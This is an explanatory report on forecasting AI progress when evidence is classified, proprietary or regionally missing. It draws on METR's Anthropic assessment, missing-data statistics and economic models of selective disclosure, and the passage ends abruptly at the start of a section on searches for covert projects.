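# Forecasting AI when key evidence is hidden: classified research, proprietary data and missing regional information

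## What an AI forecast is based on and what it cannot see

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, by what date and with what probability. They work mostly from public material, such as test scores, estimates of how many chips a company owns, revenue figures and companies' statements about their own research. Other existing facts would change a forecast, but forecasters lack access to them because a company or government keeps them secret or because the country concerned reports little. This report calls such facts *unmeasured evidence*, although someone may have measured them. Statisticians have long faced the same problem when survey questions go unanswered or patients drop out of trials, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

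### One forecast and its inputs

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for a scenario called AI 2027. In November 2026, six of its forecasters predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their forecast is a *scenario forecast*, which describes a course of events and attaches probabilities or dates to its main steps.

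Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on the same milestone arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI doing part of the work.

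Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI, then extrapolated from it in several ways. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their existing simulation model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

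The inputs behind these dates differ a good deal in who can check them:

| Input | Status |
|---|---|
| Test scores of released models | Public |
| METR's measurements of task length | Public, for released models only |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up | Self-reported |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Self-reported |
| Scores of Anthropic's unreleased models | Company data that METR reviewed |
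| Much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions | Absent: Anthropic redacted it |
| Each company's stock of chips | Outside estimates; exact counts mostly absent |
| Results from secret government programmes | Absent |

Self-reported figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. Infobae reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff estimated that the newest internal model sped up their work by up to 12 times, and that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. The staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

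### Time horizon, doubling time and H100-equivalents

The task lengths in the table are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. METR pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs the AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

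A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure the agent's own running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

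Forecasters summarise the trend by its *doubling time*, the period in which the horizon doubles. If the horizon is now h₀ and the doubling time is d, then after a time t it will be

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d).

Forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the doubling time, d. In a year, a one-hour horizon grows to 3.3 hours if d is seven months, 4.5 hours if d is five and a half, and 8 hours if d is four. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. In that April 2026 update, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of d from five and a half months to four, and Lifland lowered his from five and a half to four and a half.

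By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which METR time horizon would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. The writer Ramez Naam makes a more basic criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that tests a computer can score automatically favour clear-cut tasks, and that OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company show slower growth from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

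Analysts commonly measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert each type into H100s before adding them up. If a newer chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, a thousand of them count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The conversion rate depends on the kind of work, since a newer chip may improve more in arithmetic speed than in memory speed. Careful analysts can therefore get different totals for the same data centre.

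The harder part, though, is usually finding out how many chips there are. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, cites an estimate that a single AI company owns somewhere between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips.

### Classified, proprietary and regional evidence

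Companies hold back proprietary evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

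Classified evidence is information that governments keep secret by law. In cryptography, for example, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s, a few years before academics published it, and the agency kept the work secret until 1997. Anyone forecasting the field from journals in 1975 would have underestimated its progress by several years.

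Some evidence is missing from forecasts because of the region it comes from. METR added the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking to its time-horizon page in November 2025, but every model it added between then and May 2026 was American. Such a gap needn't involve secrecy. METR has limited staff, and before it can test an openly downloadable model, it has to find a hosting service that runs the model correctly and doesn't retain the private test tasks. Regional gaps can also involve concealment, as when chips are smuggled.

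The kinds of hidden evidence overlap. A Chinese company's training data is both proprietary and regional, and a company that works for an intelligence service may also hold classified results.

### Other reasons a forecast can fail

Some of what a forecaster doesn't know is unmeasured evidence, and some depends on events that haven't happened yet. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether somebody with access to every file and laboratory could settle the question today. That person could find out how Anthropic's newest internal model scores, but not whether investors will still be paying for larger data centres in 2029 or whether governments will agree on a slowdown. More disclosure might still help forecasters estimate the odds of those events.

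Model error is a separate problem, in which the forecaster has the facts but combines them wrongly. The AI Futures Project provides an example from its own work. In its August forecast, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. After METR's report, the group looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

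Hidden evidence may explain part of that miss. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the faster progress showed up in three unreleased models, and that Anthropic had finished training one of them in July, before the August forecast came out. An insider could therefore have had some of the relevant data while the group was still writing. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the miss came from a bad forecasting model and how much from missing data.

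A forecast also has no variable for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Someone who in 2019 tied AI progress to the size of training runs probably had no variable for *inference-time scaling*, in which a model uses more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Access to secret files helps with such a possibility only if someone inside has already had the idea.

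### Why a test result is missing

How much a gap in the evidence harms a forecast depends on why the evidence is missing. Suppose a testing laboratory wants the average score of 100 AI models. Fifty are small and score 40 each. Of the 50 large models, 25 score 70 and 25 score 90, so the true average is 60.

If a disk failure wipes out 20 results by chance, the data are *missing completely at random*. The average of the other 80 will still be near 60, and the laboratory loses only some precision.

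Suppose the laboratory can test only ten of the small models, which it draws by lot, along with all the large ones. The plain average of its 60 results is 73, which is far too high. But the laboratory knows which models are small and how many there are, so it can average each group separately, give the two groups equal weight, and get back to 60. Statisticians call this kind of missing data *missing at random*. The name is confusing because whether a result is missing depends on something known, in this case the model's size. Among models of the same size, it doesn't depend on the score.

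Finally, suppose that the companies withhold every score of 90, perhaps because it would alarm regulators. The laboratory sees large models scoring 70 and small ones scoring 40, weights the groups equally as before, and gets 55. These data are *missing not at random*: whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for what is known. If the companies had instead hidden the 70s out of embarrassment, the same procedure would have given 65. The laboratory needs to know the *selection rule*, which determines which results are published, and it generally can't work that out from the published scores alone.

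Real collections of test results are selective in some ways and not in others. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in, so a disappointing score is no reason to withhold the result. But METR tends to prioritise evaluations relevant to risks from autonomous AI, which presumably favours stronger models, and companies decide which models become public.

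Including Anthropic's unreleased models can change estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated. The company's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR put it at 1.9 and attributed the difference to the newer, unreleased models in its data, Infobae reports. The blogger thezvi draws a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at the model called Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

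Perhaps so, but the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Another explanation for the gap is that the newest models are unreleased partly because they are new, and an analyst can adjust for a model's age. The data would be missing not at random if Anthropic also held models back because they scored so well, but two growth rates aren't enough to show whether it did.

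### Censoring and truncation

A value is *censored*, or partly missing, when we know that it lies beyond some limit but not how far beyond. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For a model above that mark, the tests can show little more than that its horizon exceeds 16 hours.

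Recording a test's upper limit as a model's measured horizon makes progress appear to stall at that limit. Suppose five models are released four months apart, with true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the test can measure only up to 16 hours. If the last two are recorded as 16, the series rises from 4 to 16 hours in 16 months, which implies a doubling time of eight months instead of the true four. The usual remedy is to fit the trend using the probability that each censored value exceeds the limit, which keeps the information that the model passed 16 hours without inventing a number for it. The problem is unlikely to go away soon. In November 2026, METR reported that the capabilities useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

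*Truncation* is worse, because the case is absent from the data altogether. METR's time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, so readers know that three values are missing and can ask what would follow if they took any value (the idea behind *worst-case bounds*). A dataset of public models leaves out unreleased models entirely and doesn't show how many there are. METR's work at Anthropic revealed one that dates back to 2022, which The Indian Express lists as "Unreleased 2022". Even a model that the public eventually gets is truncated during the *release lag*, the time between when it first exists inside the company and when the public learns what it can do.

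### The gaps that secrecy causes and the gaps nobody has measured

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues (February 2026) lists three main gaps in the evidence about future AI capabilities. Researchers have limited scientific evidence for forecasting these capabilities, too little data on real-world constraints such as energy, chips and capital, and little understanding of how much AI might speed up its own development. The report also says that policymakers face a further challenge because there is limited data on how much less computing power a given level of performance needs each year (algorithmic efficiency). It does not sort these gaps by cause, and secrecy explains some of them much better than others.

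Commercial secrecy probably accounts for most of the difficulty in forecasting algorithmic efficiency. Companies know what improvements they have made to their own training methods and model designs, but they have strong commercial reasons not to disclose them. This leaves forecasters with a wide range of possible growth rates. Bengio and colleagues give a central estimate of a threefold gain per year but cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a total gain of between 8-fold and 216-fold.

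The first gap is mostly knowledge that nobody has, inside or outside a company. No method reliably predicts when a given capability will appear or where the returns to more computing power will start to shrink. The link between test scores and usefulness in real work is also poorly understood, though companies hold relevant records of how their own staff use AI. Real-world constraints are uncertain largely because they depend on future conditions, such as whether there will be enough training data after 2030, but some of the relevant information is secret, such as companies' unannounced orders for chips.

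AI's effect on AI research is the gap in the evidence where it is hardest to tell what is secret from what nobody knows. More evidence has appeared since February, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how much its staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models' scores have changed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's, and calls OpenAI's data richer than what the public saw from Anthropic. The two companies may really differ, but without the redacted material an outsider can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the companies and how much from the way progress was measured.

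Full disclosure would still leave uncertainty, though. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about it. The two organizations had also disagreed in part on an earlier question, despite shared access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied a private version of the document, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

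## When missing evidence biases a probability, and when it only makes it less stable

A forecaster who can't see a relevant fact may still have the right probability, given what she knows. That probability is only unstable, meaning it would change if the fact came out. In other cases her probability is already wrong, because she has misread the public evidence or overlooked what a company's silence implies.

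### What a probability already includes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the hypothesis that a company has a model that can carry out a week-long research project without help. A secret file at the company bears on the question. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that reading it would raise her probability to 60%, and a two-in-three chance that it would lower it to 15%. The average of those two figures, weighted by their chances, is her present forecast:

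(1/3 × 60%) + (2/3 × 15%) = 20% + 10% = 30%.

This has to be so if her beliefs are consistent. Call the hypothesis H, and let E mean that the file contains favourable evidence. If H is true, then either H and E are both true, or H is true and E is false. Adding the two cases gives

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

A coherent probability equals the average of what it would become after the forecaster saw the hidden evidence, so knowing only that a secret file exists gives her no reason to raise or lower her probability. Statisticians call this rule the law of iterated expectations, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is the source of its popular name.

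Her 30% will probably fall if she reads the file, but it isn't too high, because a rise, though less likely, would be twice as large. Lopsided expectations like this are normal for confident forecasters. If a forecaster is 95% sure of a hypothesis and thinks there is a 90% chance that the next piece of evidence will raise her probability to 99%, she must expect it to drop to 59% otherwise.

The rule also helps identify some common mistakes. If the forecaster at 30% thought the file was equally likely to move her to 60% or to 20%, the average would be 40%, so she should either forecast 40% today or change her mind about the file. Similarly, a forecaster who believes that what insiders know would, on balance, make her expect faster progress can already raise her forecast. For instance, if she knows about the release lag but still treats the best public model as the best in existence, her forecast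 is biased, and she can correct it without the secret file.

Yudkowsky illustrates the worst violation with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that judges took both a wicked life and a good life as proof of witchcraft, since they held that witches pretend to be virtuous. A forecaster reasons the same way if she takes a company's impressive results as a sign of fast progress, its poor results as a sign that it is holding back, and its silence as a sign that it is hiding something even better. If some observations would raise her estimate, at least one other possible observation has to lower it.

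Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities and averages, but not for medians, which forecasters often publish. Suppose a milestone will arrive in 2027 with probability 40% and in 2035 with probability 60%, and a file would reveal which. The forecaster's median is 2035. After she reads the file, it will be either 2027 or 2035, with a weighted average of roughly 2032. She can therefore expect her median to move about three years earlier on average, even though she has made no mistake. Her probability of arrival before 2030 is 40% now and will still average 40% after she reads the file.

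The other qualification is that the rule only tests whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent with each other. If files like the one in the example turn out to be favourable two-thirds of the time, and move her by the amounts she expected, she should have started at 45%. Her 30% would have been consistent with her other beliefs but based on a poor guess about what companies keep in their files.

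### Weight of evidence and resilience

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from its *weight*, the amount of evidence behind it. He gave the example of drawing a ball from one urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls, and from another whose proportions are unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half in both cases, but there is more evidence for that figure in the first.

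The difference appears when she draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. After a white ball from the known urn, her probability that the next ball is white stays at one half. If she began by treating every proportion in the other urn as equally likely, one white ball raises that probability to two-thirds, and eight whites in ten draws bring it to 75%. In the late 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this idea of stability under new information, which he called *resilience*. A probability is resilient if a forecaster wouldn't expect more evidence to move it much.

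One simple measure is the average size of the move the forecaster expects. For the forecast of 30% that could go to 60% or 15%, it is 20 percentage points. Another forecaster might also say 30%, but expect to move only to 33% (chance 1/3) or 28.5% (chance 2/3) after seeing the file. Her average move is 2 points. Someone who reads only the 30% can't tell the two forecasts apart.

The difference matters only if someone can read the file before acting. Suppose a government can spend 5 units on a precaution that prevents a loss of 10 units if the hypothesis is true. The precaution is worthwhile only above a probability of 50%, so at 30% the government does nothing and faces an expected loss of 3. If it could first read the file that moves the forecast to 60% or 15%, it would take the precaution at 60%, at a cost of 5, and do nothing at 15%, with an expected loss of 1.5. Its average cost would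 be 2.67 instead of 3, so the file is worth a third of a unit. For the more resilient forecast, the file is worth nothing because it can't change the decision.

If nobody can read the file and the government has to decide today, both forecasts lead to the same action, at least under the standard theory in which people maximise expected value. Some decision theorists think thin evidence justifies extra caution even then. Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect decisions.

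Resilience usually rises with the weight of evidence, but additional evidence can also make a probability less resilient. Suppose years of poor test results have led a forecaster to a stable 5%, and she then learns that the company had been testing the wrong version of its model. She has more evidence, but her probability is now easier to move. Resilience also depends on the kind of evidence that arrives. A forecast based on a dozen public tests may barely change after a thirteenth, but jump when someone reports what the company's unreleased model can do.

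### Four tests and one published result

The secret file did not bias the forecaster's probabilities on average because she had taken account of everything she could see. A source's silence is part of what she can see, and ignoring it can badly bias her probability.

In the earlier example, a company may have a model capable of week-long research projects, and the forecaster starts with a 30% probability that it does. The forecaster knows that the company runs four tests. Each test independently gives a favourable result with probability 0.6 if the company has such a model and 0.3 if it does not. The company publishes one favourable result and withholds the other three results.

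The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.429. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a favourable result, it is 0.6/0.3 = 2. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.857, or a probability of 46%. This leaves out the three missing results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a paper in economic theory, uses the term *naive belief* for a belief that depends only on disclosed experiments and their outcomes.

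Now suppose the company likes publicity, and publishes 90% of its favourable results and 20% of its unfavourable ones. It withholds a given test either because the result was favourable and fell into the unpublished 10%, or because it was unfavourable and fell into the unpublished 80%. The probabilities of withholding are

- 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 if the hypothesis is true;
- 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 if it is false.

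Each withheld result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.38/0.59 = 0.644, and the three together have a likelihood ratio of 0.644³ = 0.267. The published result still has a likelihood ratio of 2, because the 90% publication rate is the same whether or not the hypothesis is true. The odds become 0.429 × 2 × 0.267 = 0.229, so the forecaster should lower her probability from 30% to 19%, even though the only published result was favourable.

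A company that wants to conceal its strength might do the opposite, and publish 20% of its favourable results and 90% of its unfavourable ones. The probabilities of withholding a test are then

- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 if the hypothesis is true;
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 if it is false.

Each silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.677, and three together have a ratio of 4.72. The odds rise to 0.429 × 2 × 4.72 = 4.05, or a probability of 80%.

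| Selection rule | Favourable results published | Unfavourable results published | Likelihood ratio of three silences | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong publicity | 90% | 20% | 0.27 | 19% |
| Mild publicity | 60% | 40% | 0.70 | 38% |
| Same rate for both | 50% | 50% | 1 | 46% |
| Mild concealment | 40% | 60% | 1.44 | 55% |
| Strong concealment | 20% | 90% | 4.72 | 80% |

Whether the naive 46% is too high or too low depends on the selection rule. If the company publishes favourable results at rate f and unfavourable ones at rate u, the probability that it withholds a test if the hypothesis is true, minus the probability if it is false, is 0.3 × (u − f). Silence therefore supports the hypothesis if the company publishes unfavourable results more readily, counts against it if the company publishes favourable ones more readily, and carries no information only if the two rates are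 equal.

Once the forecaster has allowed for the rule, the withheld results no longer bias her forecast, but they still leave it unstable. Under strong publicity, there is an 81% chance that all three withheld results are unfavourable, in which case seeing them would lower her forecast from 19% to 14%. There is a 17% chance that exactly one is favourable, which would raise her forecast to 36%. In the remaining 2% of cases, two or three are favourable, and her forecast would rise to 66% or 87% respectively. Weighted by their probabilities, these possible forecasts average 19%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

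The example makes the forecaster's task easier by telling her how many tests the company ran. Under strong publicity, the probability would be 36% instead of 19% if the company had run only two tests and withheld one, and 1% if it had run eleven and withheld ten. Under strong concealment, the eleven-test case would give 99%. The example also assumes that the company decides separately whether to withhold each result. If a lawyer withheld all three results under a blanket policy, without looking at them, their absence would not be evidence either way.

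### When silence means bad news

Considering what a company gains by publishing helps forecasters guess its selection rule. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain assumptions, everyone with something to disclose will disclose it.

Take a laboratory whose model has a test score anywhere from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely. The argument needs these premises:

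1. Outsiders know that the laboratory has a score.
2. The laboratory can prove its score, and though it can keep quiet, it can't lie.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. The laboratory wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible, and they know this.
5. Outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and the laboratory expects them to.

If all laboratories stayed silent, outsiders would assume each one had the average score of 50, so any laboratory with more than 50 would do better to publish. Once those had published, outsiders would expect a silent laboratory to have a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Laboratories above 25 would then publish too, which would lower the average for silent laboratories to 12.5. This would continue until only a laboratory with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders took silence to mean zero. Economists call this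 process *unravelling*.

If all the premises held for AI companies, forecasters would have little unmeasured evidence to worry about, but the premises are demanding. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines a broad class of games between an informed sender and a receiver. It finds that, with other preferences, partial disclosure or no disclosure can also be an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

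#### Disclosure is costly

Publishing a result can help competitors, attract regulators or take up staff time. Suppose these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points on the score. A laboratory with a score of 20 then gets a net benefit of 10 points from publishing. If all laboratories below 20 stay silent, outsiders expect a silent laboratory to have a score of 10, so a laboratory at 20 is indifferent and those below it prefer silence. If the drawbacks are equivalent to 40 points, laboratories with scores of up to 80 stay silent. Their average score is 40, so silence lowers outsiders' estimate only slightly from the overall average of 50.

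Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that this result has exceptions. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, outsiders will think so poorly of silent firms that every firm pays to disclose, even at a moderate cost. The paper also allows costs to differ between firms in ways that outsiders can't observe, so a silent firm may have a poor result, or a good one that would be unusually expensive to reveal.

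#### The holder may have nothing to disclose

The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is ambiguous when outsiders aren't sure that the holder knows anything. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the laboratory never ran the test, and that it can't prove this. Laboratories with scores above 33 will then publish, and those with scores below 33 will stay silent, which makes them look the same as laboratories with no score. Outsiders can work out that half of the silent laboratories have no score (they would average 50 if tested) and the other half have a score below 33 (average about 17). The average across both groups is about 33, so a laboratory with that score does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

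Ignorance of this kind is common in AI testing. For some of the recent AI models without a METR time horizon, perhaps nobody has a good estimate. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails throughout a family of disclosure models because outsiders don't know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender can't prove that it has no more. One of these disclosure models, by Hyun Song Shin, is close to the example with four tests. In it, each result has two possible values, and the sender may disclose any subset of the results.

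Even a sender who certainly has information may have only old information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models holders whose observations are exact when made but differ in age. When certifying a result is costly, holders with fresh observations certify them, while those with stale ones stay silent.

#### The holder is hiding strength

The assumption that the laboratory wants to look as good as possible can also be wrong. Suppose a score above 80 would reveal a method so valuable that the laboratory never publishes such a score, but it can publish any other score and still wants to impress. The silent laboratories are then those that scored above 80 or below about 43. Their average score is 43, so silence still suggests a slightly lower score. But the chance that a silent laboratory scored above 80 is 32%, up from 20% before considering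 the silence. A forecaster who worries mainly about very capable hidden models should therefore become more worried, even though her estimate of the average falls.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) gives a military example. In late November 1950 over 300,000 Chinese soldiers were already in North Korea, but American commanders believed that at most about 70,000 had entered Korea, against more than 440,000 troops on the United Nations side. The Chinese soldiers had marched over mountain roads, hidden by day and stood still whenever aircraft appeared. China had made no visible preparations for a major war, and US officials took this as a sign that it wouldn't fight one.

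What puzzled Slantchev was that China apparently wanted to deter the Americans, which would have been easier if they had known about its army. His model has a challenger who makes a demand and an opponent who accepts it or goes to war. If war comes, the opponent also decides whether to mobilise more forces, and will do so only if the challenger seems strong enough to make it worthwhile. The opponent mobilises once the probability that the challenger is strong exceeds

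(k − w) / (s − w),

where k is the cost of mobilising, and w and s are the amounts by which it reduces a weak and a strong challenger's chance of winning. If mobilising costs as much as 10 percentage points of victory, and cuts a weak challenger's chance by 5 points and a strong one's by 25, the threshold is (10 − 5)/(25 − 5) = 25%.

A strong challenger would like his opponent to be convinced that he is strong while they bargain, but to think the probability is below 25% if they end up fighting. In equilibrium, he sometimes makes the same modest demand a weak challenger would. He gets less from bargaining but can surprise her if they fight. The opponent therefore can't conclude that a challenger is weak because he hasn't signaled strength.

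This is a model of war, so its lesson applies better to a government's covert programme than to a company that needs customers and investors. Even governments don't always prefer to hide their strength. *Conceal or Reveal?*, on secret military capabilities in peacetime, qualifies the common view that states have little incentive to reveal them, pointing out that a capability nobody knows about doesn't impress any adversary. The meaning of a failed search for a covert project therefore depends on both the quality of the search and what the project's sponsor wants others to believe.

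### How people read silence in experiments

The unravelling argument also assumes that outsiders are suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, and the researchers recorded both sides' choices and asked about their beliefs.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so largely because they expected receivers to be too trusting.

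A little too much trust is enough to stop the process. Suppose a sender holds a number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. If receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent, a sender with a 2 gains half a point by hiding it. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then stay silent, and their true average is 1.5, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high. If receivers instead guessed 1 after every silence, a sender with a 2 would do better by disclosing it.

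Similar mistakes seem to occur outside the laboratory. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades that found more concealment than the theory predicts. The paper's own experiment is closer to the situation of someone forecasting AI, who often sees a few results chosen from many. Senders saw the true state of affairs and a set of noisy signals about it, and could show the receiver at most one or three of those signals, depending on the treatment. The number of signals available also varied, and was 10, 50 or the same as the limit.

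Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more signals to choose from, but they were still too optimistic in every treatment. Their errors about selected evidence were about as large as their errors about concealed evidence. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. Senders with signals to spare mostly stopped withholding and showed their best ones. A minority of senders were more honest than the theory predicts and, when the true state was low, held back high signals that would have misled the receiver.

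Suppose the company in the four-test example can publish only one result, and picks a favourable one if it has any. With one test, a favourable result raises the forecaster's probability from 30% to 46%. With ten tests, the company will have at least one favourable result more than 99.9% of the time if the hypothesis is true, and 97% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.03, so the forecaster should move from 30% to 31%. A law requiring the company to publish one result would change almost nothing, because the company would have published its best one anyway. Farina and colleagues reach the same conclusion about mandatory disclosure when senders have many more signals than they can show.

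In another experiment, reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes they could disclose. Those with two disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed one attribute and left out the other. The receivers did not become more suspicious.

These were games with known rules, and professional forecasters may well be more careful than the participants. But Jin and colleagues associate improvement with repeated feedback, which is hard to get when forecasting AI. Forecasters seldom learn what a company withheld, and when they do, it is often years later.

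### Forecasting when the selection rule is unknown

A practical objection is that forecasters don't know that a company publishes 90% of its favourable results and 20% of its unfavourable ones. If they can only guess the selection rule, it might be more honest to ignore the silence and stay at 46%.

The numbers don't support this. Suppose the forecaster thinks the strong publicity rule and the strong concealment rule are equally likely, and that the same rule applies to all four tests. The chance that a particular test is favourable and published, while the other three are withheld, is as follows.

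| Selection rule | If the hypothesis is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Strong publicity | 0.54 × 0.38³ = 0.0296 | 0.27 × 0.59³ = 0.0555 |
| Strong concealment | 0.12 × 0.52³ = 0.0169 | 0.06 × 0.31³ = 0.0018 |
| Average | 0.0233 | 0.0286 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.0233/0.0286 = 0.81, which lowers the forecaster's probability from 30% to 26%. Although she began evenly divided between two rules that push in opposite directions, she ends up 20 points below the naive answer because the pattern of publication is also evidence about which rule the company follows. A company that published one favourable result and withheld three others is much more likely to be seeking publicity than concealing its strength. This raises the probability of the publicity rule from 50% to 88%, so the final 26% is an average weighted towards the 19% she would reach if she were sure of that rule.

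Ignoring the silence therefore also means guessing at the selection rule. That guess is right if results go missing for reasons unrelated to what they show, as when a tester can't find a suitable hosting service for a model. But if strong publicity and strong concealment are the only possibilities, a forecaster who says 46% is implicitly giving strong publicity a prior probability of only 14%, which she would probably not defend if asked.

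The objection is right that the result is sensitive to choices the forecaster can't fully justify. If she adds a third rule, under which the company publishes half of all results whatever they show, and gives each rule a one-third chance, she gets 32% instead of 26%. She should report that sensitivity along with her probability. Guessing at motives can also lead her to reason like Spee's judges, treating everything the company does as support for what she already believed. A good precaution is to write down, before looking at what the company has published, how often she expects it to publish each kind of result.

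Researchers can sometimes estimate the selection rule. In the model by Bertomeu and colleagues, investors don't know what disclosure costs a particular firm, so they average over the possible costs when they interpret its silence. The economists fitted the model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings and estimated that disclosure was expensive on average, with a cost that varied widely between firms. The managers also volunteered a good deal of bad news, which the classic models without random costs rule out.

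AI forecasters have much less to work with, because there are only a few leading AI companies, they change their policies, and some withheld results never come out. Reviewers who also see the withheld material, as METR did at Anthropic, can help even if the company later redacts their evidence, because their overall conclusion reflects results that the public can't see. A forecaster who trusts them has less need to guess why those results are missing.

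## What it means when a search for hidden AI projects finds nothing

In the four-test example, the forecaster knew that the company had run the tests, even though it could keep the results secret. With a *covert project*, an AI development effort whose existence or scale someone deliberately conceals, she doesn't know whether there is one. Intelligence agencies, researchers and journalists can look for such a project. If they find nothing, she should lower her probability that it exists, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to find it if it existed.

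### Updating on a failed search

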